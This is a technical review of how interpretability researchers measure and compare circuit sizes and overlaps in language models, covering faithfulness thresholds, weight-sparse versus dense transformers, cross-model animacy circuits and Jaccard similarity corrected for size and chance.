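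The two controls also roughly show how much sizes vary for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. They differ by one grid step at both 70% (512 and 1,000 edges) and 95% (16,000 and 8,000), so a lead of one step is weak evidence. The main pair differs by two steps at 90% and three at 95%, and the FineWeb pair by two at both, so the finding at high faithfulness looks real. The model with a radius of 10% and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 leads by only one step at 90%.

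On the task with years, the robust model also needs fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness, 2,000 against the standard model's 8,000. The two tie at 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, with 128 or 256 edges. The gap at 95% is fragile, because the standard model reaches 0.94 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.87 at 4,000 and passes 0.95 only at 8,000. More importantly, the robust model is much worse at this task, so its circuit might be smaller because it reproduces a weaker behaviour. Elimadi rightly doesn't rest the main claim on this result.

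### Should a circuit begin at 85%?

Elimadi argues that a subgraph below 85% faithfulness doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to be a circuit. On this view, the standard model's lead at 70% doesn't count because neither subgraph is a circuit, and the robust model never needs the larger circuit. The paper acknowledges that this measure has no standard threshold, so it reports results at all five.

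A high bar has some merit, because a subgraph that recovers half of a behaviour may omit an essential part of the mechanism, and how quickly a ranking reaches that point is weak evidence of how large the whole mechanism is. But the curves give no reason to prefer 85% to 80%, the threshold that Tigges and colleagues chose. The 85% bar also lies just above the point where the two curves cross, so it excludes the one target that favours the standard model.

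What 85% means depends on the contrasting prompts too. If swapping the names exactly reverses the model's preference, which the symmetry of the task makes plausible, a circuit with a faithfulness of $F$ has $2F - 1$ times the full model's logit difference:

| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the full logit difference | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

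A subgraph at 70% still gives the right name a higher logit on average, by two fifths of the usual margin, so it doesn't obviously fail the task. Hanna and colleagues use contrasting prompts that leave the model roughly undecided, so their 85% means 85% of the full logit difference. To keep that much on Elimadi's scale, a circuit would need a faithfulness of about 92.5%, which takes 16,000 edges in the standard model and 2,000 in the robust one. This conversion is rough, because changing the contrasting prompts also changes what the ablated part of the model contributes. Still, an 85% threshold borrowed from another study can give either a tie between the two models or an eightfold difference, depending on whether it is converted.

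The upper targets are also a problem, because they can require very large circuits. At 95%, the standard model's circuit contains 49% of all possible edges, so the comparison measures how widely the last part of the behaviour is spread, or how badly EAP-IG ranks the edges responsible for it. The tie at 1,000 edges would matter more to someone who wants to know how many edges to study by hand.

Elimadi's appendix defines circuit size as the first size to reach 85%, and adds the area as a finer-grained comparison. The models tie on size, and the standard model does better on area. The main text instead defines size at several targets from 85% up, and draws its main conclusion from 90% and 95%. Reporting the whole set was the better decision, but choosing the targets before seeing the curves would have been more convincing.

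The answer to Elimadi's original question also depends on the faithfulness target. The robust model's internal representations became simpler by several measures. A sparse autoencoder of fixed size reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words of the IOI prompts, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. Yet the robust model's circuit was no smaller than the standard model's at 85% faithfulness, though it was much smaller at 95%. In the robust model, 276 features account for 90% of the total attribution (the summed size of the features' estimated effects), compared with 343 in the standard model, but those 276 are a slightly larger share of the active features (23.1% against 21.3%).

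When two models' faithfulness curves cross, which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness target. Researchers should therefore report sizes at targets on both sides of the crossing, along with the curves, and say which targets they chose in advance. Here, the two models need about the same number of edges to reach 80–85% faithfulness, but the adversarially trained model needs far fewer to exceed 90%.

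### One circuit per model

Elimadi's paper is a single-author preprint that covers one architecture, one kind of adversarial training and one task with matched accuracy. The autoencoder results come from three random seeds, but each model's circuit sizes come from one training run and one set of 200 prompts, with no error bars. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size can fluctuate considerably during training while the algorithm stays the same. Training several standard models with different seeds would show how often one reaches 95% at 2,000 edges by chance.

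Repeating the discovery on resampled prompts would take much less compute. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used bootstrapping to do this 100 times for each of several tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits with different edges can be the same size, so this result doesn't directly undermine Elimadi's sizes. But the same resampling would give a range for each size at target, and that range could be wide on the standard model's plateau.

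Pooling the two word orders may also affect circuit sizes. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates of the same task, including IOI. A ranking averaged over both orders has to cover both circuits. Adversarial training might make the two overlap more, which would shrink the pooled circuit without simplifying either mechanism. Separate curves for the two orders would show whether this happens, and Elimadi's prompts are already split evenly between them.

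The method used to rank edges may affect faithfulness more than adversarial training does. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, chosen by plain EAP, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on one word order and 0.12 on the other, when each was tested on the order used to find it. Elimadi's EAP-IG circuits had 0.87 and 0.91 with 3% of the edges. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but this gap is far larger than any between the standard and robust models at that size.

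How a circuit is built from the selected edges also affects the results. Elimadi normally keeps the top edges whether or not they connect. To test whether EAP-IG would still do better than EAP-GP, Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a procedure that keeps them connected. EAP-IG still did better, and its area on IOI rose by 0.81, three times the difference between the two models. A change of that size could also move the points where the curves reach 90% and 95%, so the comparison between the standard and robust models needs the same check at those targets.

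## Sparse and dense transformers pruned to the same task loss

A circuit with 85% faithfulness recovers 85% of its own model's performance, however good or bad that model is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead prune a sparse and a dense transformer until both circuits have the same loss on a task, then compare the circuits' sizes. The sparse model's circuits are about 16 times smaller at any given loss. But the researchers measure size in individual weights, and a dense model has far more weights between any two groups of neurons.

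### Weight-sparse models and learned masks

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream (Gao and colleagues call these dimensions channels). In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are exactly zero, and each neuron connects to only a few channels. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a fully dense model and reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. All the models are trained on Python code, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 channels.

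The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

Pruning removes nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value vector), or a single residual channel at the point where a component reads it or writes to it. Every node gets a learned number, and the node stays in the circuit if its number is positive. The program trains these numbers to minimise

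$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. It then searches for the value of $k$ that just meets the target loss. Removed nodes stay fixed at their average over the pretraining data. Unlike an average over the task's own prompts, this also removes much of the signal that is constant across the task.

At every target loss, pruning with learned masks produces much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient scores. Gao and colleagues retune the search for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, so the dense model gets as much effort as the sparse one. They report that the early runs are poor and the later ones dramatically better, so the size of a "smallest" circuit still depends on how long the search runs.

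The usual target is a cross-entropy of 0.15. A circuit that always gives the right token a probability of 86% has this loss, since $-\ln 0.86 \approx 0.15$, while guessing evenly between two options gives a loss of 0.69. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, a guide to the published models, lists a very old set of pruning runs that targeted a fixed number of nodes, but all the later sets target a fixed loss.

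### Sixteen times fewer edges

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss and varied the target task loss to which they pruned both. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target, so the choice of target didn't change which model had the smaller circuits, whereas it did for Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2 small.

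The researchers average over tasks with the geometric mean, so 16 is also the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. A ratio of 4 on ten tasks and 64 on the other ten would also give 16.

They also ablated only the circuit's nodes, leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The rest of the network therefore can't do the task without those nodes. This doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model normally uses, because ablating one essential step would have the same effect.

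The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the type of mark to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted, including time removing superfluous nodes by hand, so the 12 nodes are fewer than the pruning program found.

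A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the average and make the whole model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a low loss, because it comes from the full model, on inputs that were not used in pruning. The diagram of the circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

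### Counting weights and counting nodes

An edge in Gao and colleagues' circuits is a nonzero weight inside a component, such as the weight with which a neuron reads one channel, whereas an EAP edge links two components. They count a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another as 3 nodes and 2 edges. If a later component reads the channel that the neuron wrote to, no weight connects the two directly, so the link apparently adds no edges to the count. This would explain how the string circuit can have fewer edges than nodes, when connecting 12 nodes would normally take at least 11 edges.

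Gao and colleagues define an edge but give no separate rule for counting the edges in a pruned circuit. Presumably they count every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If so, a dense model's edge count includes all of its weights between those nodes, whether or not they are necessary for the task.

Suppose a circuit keeps 10 neurons of one MLP, 20 channels they read from, and 20 channels they write to. In a dense model, the circuit has $20 \cdot 10 + 10 \cdot 20 = 400$ edges. In a sparse model where each neuron reads from two of these channels and writes to two, it has 40. Both circuits have 50 nodes, but the dense one is ten times as large when size is measured in edges.

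Perhaps only 40 of the dense model's 400 weights matter, but the method does not remove the other 360. The penalty $\lambda k$ is on nodes, so the search does not minimize the number of edges. Gao and colleagues concede that pruning edges directly would be better, but say they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

There is a case for counting every weight in the dense model's circuit, because anyone who wants to explain the circuit completely has to examine all 400, if only to show that most do nothing. But the sixteenfold gap then partly reflects how many weights each node has, which the researchers fixed when they trained the models. The same applies to their finding that wider models have smaller circuits when the number of nonzero weights stays the same. As they point out, widening a model this way leaves fewer weights per node.

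Gao and colleagues report the gap between sparse and dense models only in edges, but a replication by Drori (2026), *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reports it in nodes. Drori trained two-layer transformers, one dense and three sparse, on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to solve a simplified form of IOI, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. So sparse models can keep part of their advantage when circuits are measured in nodes. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, and Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their mean, so we can't infer from these results how much of the factor of 16 would remain.

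A study of image classifiers shows that the unit can completely change the answer. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained the rest to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. All the versions have the same 74,160 nodes. Zhang trimmed their circuits until each agreed equally well with its own model's decisions, after correcting for chance agreement.

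| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| The same weights as a share of the dense model's | 22.8% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The last row follows from the one above it, since 30% of 24.2% is 7.3%. The sparse circuits have about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. Pruning removed weights both inside and outside the circuits without reducing the number of nodes involved in the decisions.

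Zhang's result doesn't refute that of Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around that constraint, whereas later pruning removes weights from an existing computation. Drori's node counts fit this explanation. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test it, but Zhang hasn't done that.

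Counting only nodes can mislead in the other direction. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that a circuit with few units can still have many connections if each unit reads from and writes to everything. Their method approximates a trained weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$, with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit with few connections. They compare this method with other ways of splitting the same model into units only when the resulting substitute models predict text almost equally well before pruning (a difference in loss of at most 0.001). Across tasks in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, their circuits reached the same targets with both fewer units and fewer edges, which makes the advantage much harder to attribute to the choice of unit.

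### What a matched loss leaves open

Circuits matched on loss really do the task equally well, and nobody needs to ask what 85% stands for in each model. But a circuit can meet the target without resembling the model it came from. Suppose that one model has a loss of 0.02 on a task and another 0.10, and that both would guess, with a loss of 0.69, if fully ablated. Measured on loss, a circuit at 0.15 has a faithfulness of

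$$\frac{0.69-0.15}{0.69-0.02} \approx 0.81 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.69-0.15}{0.69-0.10} \approx 0.92.$$

The weaker model's circuit has to reproduce more of its model, so it will tend to be larger. If a model's own loss were 0.30, above the target, its circuit could reach the target only by doing the task better than the model.

Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by matching the models' pretraining loss. They also found that the sparse and dense models largely struggle to predict the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. The models are therefore probably similar on most of the 20 tasks, although equal loss on Python code overall doesn't guarantee equal loss on each task.

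Rescaling the logits can also let a circuit reach the target loss with a much weaker preference for the right token than the full model has. Pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled. For example, a circuit might prefer the right token by a logit difference of 0.5 on every prompt, where the full model's difference is 4. The circuit's loss is 0.47, far from the target. Multiplying its logits by 4 lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target even though the circuit's original logit difference was an eighth of the model's. OpenAI's guide lists pruning runs with this rescaling separately from others, so the rescaling may not affect every published circuit.

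Drori looked for circuits that pass the test but misrepresent the model, and found several. One set of pruning runs used a nonsense task: continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with a loss below 0.05. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A faithfulness score would probably have revealed the problem with the nonsense circuit, because the full model presumably can't do the nonsense task.

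Some pruned circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. The full model chooses the pronoun using an attention head that attends to the earlier name. The pruned circuit contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. This still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. In other circuits, individual nodes changed roles, such as one that marked male names in the full model but female names after pruning.

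The most troubling result comes from the simplified IOI task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned on prompts where the two names have opposite genders, so a circuit can get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the one that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a loss of 0.15. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, whereas the full model gives it 81% on average, so the full model must be using the correct rule. An equal-faithfulness target wouldn't have helped if it were measured on the original prompts, because both rules give the same answers there.

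Normalisation may be part of the cause. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing nodes makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can look decisive. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's value, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They also generalised better to names of the same gender in one model, but worse in another.

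This amplification can bias a comparison because it doesn't affect all models equally. Zhang found that without a limit on it, the agreement between circuit and model fell from 0.78 to 0.63 in the dense vision transformer, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 in a version with 90% of its weights removed. Circuits from pruned models can then look smaller than those from dense models just because of this difference. Zhang also trained circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, since training on labels rewards a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

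Gao and colleagues conceded that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, and also swaps the values of nodes that are supposed to mean the same thing. They argued that mean ablation was still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense circuit is a counterexample of sorts, since pruning created an ability out of ablated parts.

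The comparison isn't direct, because Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that zero ablation gives larger circuits. Another commenter proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate to maximize the loss. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of ablations would then fail.

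Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion against sparse training. Drori leaves it to further work to test whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method finds faithful ones.

### Size as a measure of interpretability

Gao and colleagues use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability but call it only a proxy. They also tried replacing each node's activation with one of just two values, which would let a reader describe the node as on or off. Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but generally makes this replacement work less well, although the results are noisy. A model can therefore become more interpretable by one measure and less by the other. Some nodes that can't be reduced to two values still seemed understandable, such as one with separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

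In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights instead of circuits, so they don't have to choose a circuit size or target. They set a single weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function to identify such places. Then they restore the weight only where the function applies. The weight counts as interpretable if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function must apply to at most half of the text and keep working on new text.

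By this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights were interpretable in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read, without relying on the pruning method that Drori criticises. But the test still treats single weights as the unit, which may not suit dense models. Ablating one weight of a dense model rarely changes the loss much, leaving less of an effect to describe, and the model's interpretable parts may be combinations of many weights. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

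## Comparing circuits across Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GPT-2

Elimadi's two models share an architecture, and Gao and colleagues trained their sparse and dense models on the same kind of data. Models from different companies usually differ in both architecture and training data. Punzo and colleagues looked for the circuit behind one ability, telling from context whether an animate or an inanimate noun should come next, in Google's Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small. In each model they took the smallest circuit they found with at least 85% faithfulness. The largest of the four circuits has over 12 times as many edges as the smallest, but the size ranking almost reverses when each circuit is measured as a share of its model's edges.

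### Four animacy circuits

Each prompt is an unfinished passive sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like "storm". The clean and contrasting prompts differ only in the verb. Several nouns could complete each prompt, so the task score is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

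A model succeeds on a pair of prompts if the score is positive after the first verb and negative after the second. Guessing would succeed on a quarter of pairs. The four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, and Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs each model succeeded on. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 500 of these pairs and tested circuits on the rest, starting with circuits of 30 edges.

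They also merged the query, key and value edges between the same two components into one. GPT-2's circuit of 1,342 merged edges therefore corresponds to 3,111 edges under the usual count. All four models reached the target.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged edges in the circuit | 1,342 | 4,992 | 12,017 | 16,806 |
| Share of all merged edges | 11.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
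| Components in the circuit | 109 | 156 | 668 | 508 |
| Share of all components | 69% | 51% | 56% | 72% |
| Faithfulness | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Task accuracy | 94% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The shares come from the earlier formula for the number of edges, with $H+1$ in place of $3H+1$ because each source now sends only one edge to a head. For Qwen, the result matches the 1.74% that Punzo and colleagues report. They report only a range of 7–13% for the other three models.

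GPT-2's circuit has the fewest edges but is the largest as a share of its model's edges. Qwen's is the smallest by share but has the second-highest number of edges. One of the paper's explanations is that Qwen's circuit may perform poorly on new sentences because it is much smaller than the others. This explanation works only if share is the right measure of size, since Qwen's circuit has more than twice as many edges as Gemma's.

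Every circuit also includes more than half of its model's components. A circuit with 1.7% of the edges can sound compact while including 56% of the components. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that animacy is less localized than other tasks that researchers have traced.

The sizes are approximate. Llama's circuit exceeds the faithfulness target, so a smaller one that the search didn't try might have been enough. When the researchers repeated discovery on the 3,076 pairs that all four models get right, only Qwen's circuit changed size. It fell to 8,836, which makes Llama's circuit 1.9 times the size of Qwen's instead of 1.4 times. Faithfulness is also an average of ratios, which a few pairs can distort.

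### Comparing models whose edges don't correspond

An edge from a particular head in GPT-2 has no counterpart in Qwen, so researchers can't compare the two circuits edge by edge. They can instead compare what the components do, where they are in the model, or what happens when someone intervenes on them.

Punzo and colleagues examined each model's core, the components connected by its 20 highest-ranked edges. They conclude that the models share a broad pattern in which information about the verb is available around the first MLP and later MLPs turn it into a preference for one kind of noun. Attention heads mostly move information between positions. In Llama, a head at "by" reads from the verb, and a later head at "the" reads from "by". Gemma's core has only two heads and clearly shows only the first of these steps. Most heads in Qwen's core are in the first layer and attend to their own position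 or nearby ones, with no clear relay.

This is rather weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so the relevant information has to enter at the verb in any model. It is also unsurprising that later components affect the output more directly. The researchers call their account of the components' roles preliminary.

A role can also be so common that finding it in two models means little. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studies models with about a billion parameters and reports that 43% to 78% of their attention heads attend mainly to the first token. Several heads in GPT-2's animacy core do this too. The same paper found that, on IOI, models differ in which heads matter and in the type of attention pattern that carries the effect. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm at different sizes within the Pythia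 family, so agreement within a family may not extend to others.

Researchers usually compare the locations of components across models by dividing each component's layer by the number of layers in its model. Li and Subramani did this for circuits containing a fixed share of the components, from 1% to 30%, in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Most of the selected components were in later layers, but EAP-IG selected more from early layers than RelP did. The relative depth of a circuit's components therefore depends partly on the discovery method. Two components at the same relative depth may also do unrelated things.

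They also report what share of each circuit consists of MLPs. With EAP-IG and 10% of the components, it was 93.5% and 98.5% in two Gemma models but at most 41% in Llama 3.2 3B. This looks like a difference between families, but much of it is arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs among 234 components, so MLPs alone can fill a 10% circuit. Llama has 28 among 700, so even a 70-component circuit with every MLP in it would be only 40% MLPs. (Their circuits combine results from many prompts and can be slightly smaller than 10%, which would explain the extra point.)

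With interventions, researchers can compare circuits without matching their parts, by running the same test on each model and comparing the effects. Punzo and colleagues tried their circuits on passive sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentences for testing grammar. The circuits preferred nouns for people 95% of the time in GPT-2, 91% in Llama, 70% in Gemma and 33% in Qwen, compared with 84% to 92% for the full models. The circuits behave differently, but the test can't show why. All the sentences call for a person, so a circuit that preferred nouns for people regardless of the verb would get a perfect score.

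Cross-model studies can also compare circuits for different tasks within each model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five tasks test linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five, including IOI, test reasoning, knowledge or tracking a situation. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with 85% faithfulness. They then compared the circuits for every pair of tasks within each model and averaged the results across models.

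The circuits for tasks of linguistic form overlapped with one another only slightly more than with circuits for other tasks. The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks to measure what they call cross-task faithfulness. Tasks of linguistic form clustered together on this measure, so a circuit for one of them can partly perform another even though the two share few edges. Averaging over five models makes the pattern less likely to be specific to one model, but it could also hide a model family that behaves differently.

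### Overlap between circuits of different sizes

Edges do correspond between two tasks in the same model, or between a model and its fine-tuned copy. Having the same architecture isn't enough. If two models start training from different random weights, the third head of a layer in one may do the work of the seventh in the other. Where edges correspond, the usual measure of overlap is the one that Méloux and colleagues used, the Jaccard similarity:

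$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ can't exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger's, because the intersection can't be larger than the smaller circuit and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Elimadi's standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and the robust one needed 1,000, so the similarity of these circuits is at most 0.25, even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller. The limit is 1 at 85% faithfulness, where the circuits are the same size, and 0.125 at 95%. The models could therefore appear to diverge as the faithfulness target rises just because their circuit sizes diverge.

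Punzo and colleagues replaced common nouns with names of people, places and organisations, repeated circuit discovery in each model, and compared the new circuit with the original. Both circuits had at least 85% faithfulness. The overlap coefficient in the table is the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit, $|A \cap B| / \min(|A|,|B|)$. In the last column, both circuits are the size of the original.

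| Model | Sizes of the two circuits | Highest possible $J$ | $J$ | Overlap coefficient | $J$ at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 and 995 | 0.741 | 0.416 | 0.690 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 and 4,992 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.809 | 0.680 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 and 8,836 | 0.735 | 0.364 | 0.630 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 and 1,358 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.937 | 0.452 |

Llama's two circuits have by far the lowest Jaccard similarity but the highest overlap coefficient, because the larger circuit contains 94% of the smaller one. When the two circuits are the same size, they are about as similar as GPT-2's.

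The size of Llama's smaller circuit is questionable. Its faithfulness is 0.97, but a circuit with 6,143 edges from the same ranking scored 1.54, so the first size to exceed 85% faithfulness is weak evidence of how many edges the task needs.

### Correcting for size and chance

Unlike Jaccard similarity, the overlap coefficient can reach its maximum even when two circuits differ in size. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute and check arithmetic, reports both measures separately at each token position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead reports containment in both directions, meaning the share of each circuit that lies in the other. This shows which circuit contains more of the other, which the overlap coefficient does not.

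A large circuit will contain much of a small one even if they are unrelated, and a circuit with every edge contains every other circuit. Hanna and colleagues saw this when they compared circuits from ten tasks by measuring how much of each circuit the others contained. Circuit size seemed to dominate the results, with large circuits containing much more of the others than small ones did.

A chance baseline shows how much overlap to expect from size alone. Suppose a model has $N$ edges and two random circuits each contain a share $p$ of them. They have about $p^2N$ edges in common and $2pN - p^2N$ in total, so

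$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If two circuits contain randomly chosen shares $p$ and $q$ of the edges, their expected Jaccard similarity is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$. This is 0.005 when both circuits have 1% of the edges, 0.053 when both have 10% and 0.33 when both have 50%. Their expected overlap coefficient is the larger of the two shares.

Llama's two animacy circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 0.075 at equal faithfulness and 0.452 at equal size. The similarities expected by chance are about 0.005 and 0.037, so the measured values are about 14 and 12 times chance. The measured values differ by a factor of six, but they are nearly the same relative to chance.

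Expressing similarity as a multiple of chance favours small circuits, so readers need both the similarity and the chance value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits found with different random seeds. For IOI, the typical Jaccard similarity was 0.53, or 205 times chance. For the Docstring task it was higher, at 0.76, but only 45 times chance, because the Docstring circuits take up a larger share of their graph and random circuits of the same size would overlap more.

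Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for the task with years by varying the discovery settings. Of the 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. Two random circuits of 100 edges have an expected similarity of about 0.0015 if they draw from all the edges, but about 0.12 if they draw from those 464. Some edges seem to be candidates whatever the settings, so almost any overlap looks high against a baseline that draws from all the edges.

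A stricter baseline is the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit in the same model. In Li and Subramani's 10% circuits, those found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, more than ten times the 0.053 expected by chance. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Hanna and colleagues found much less overlap between tasks in their five models, with a median edge overlap of 0.11, but every circuit included every MLP. An overlap well above 0.05 is little evidence that fine-tuning preserved a task's mechanism if unrelated tasks overlap just as much.

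Repeating discovery on the same model gives an upper reference point for similarity. With different random seeds and samples, Punzo and colleagues obtained Jaccard similarities between 0.8 and 1. When they switched to the prompts that all four models get right, Qwen's new circuit was the least similar to its old one, at 0.70. But the new circuit was smaller, so the similarity could not have been higher than 0.735, and 97% of its edges were in the old circuit, the highest share of the four models.

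Even with these corrections, one faithfulness target is not enough. A researcher can compute the overlap at 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% faithfulness from the same rankings, and report the circuit sizes, the highest possible overlap and the overlap expected by chance at each target. If Elimadi's circuits overlapped heavily at 85% and the larger one contained nearly all of the smaller at 95%, this would suggest that the models share a core of edges and that the standard model adds many more. Low containment at every target would suggest that the models rely on different edges, or that the method ranks the same edges differently.

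### The case for a fixed size

Overlap is much easier to interpret when the circuits are the same size, because the highest possible Jaccard similarity is 1 and the chance value is the same for every pair of circuits from the same graph. The overlap coefficient adds no information, since it can be calculated from the Jaccard similarity. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing facts in language models, relies on equal sizes when it compares 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each of size 3,000. All 19,900 pairs can share one random baseline, whereas circuits matched on faithfulness could need a different baseline for each pair.

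Comparing circuits at a fixed size also gives a result for a model that never reaches the faithfulness target. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* keeps 5% of the edges in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On a task that requires tracking which property belongs to which entity, Qwen's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.80 with EAP-IG and 0.25 with plain EAP. A table limited to circuits that reach 85% would leave both cells blank, even though the first circuit nearly reaches the target and the second recovers little of the behaviour.

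Comparing circuits at a fixed size can reveal a similarity that comparing sizes at a target faithfulness would miss. When Punzo and colleagues ablated only the 20 highest-ranked edges, faithfulness fell below 0.06 in all four models. None of the other sets of 20 edges they tried brought it below 0.58. The circuits that reach 85% faithfulness differ greatly in size, but each model depends on a few top-ranked edges. However, these include the connection from the input to the first MLP, and cutting off the verb there could disable many different mechanisms.

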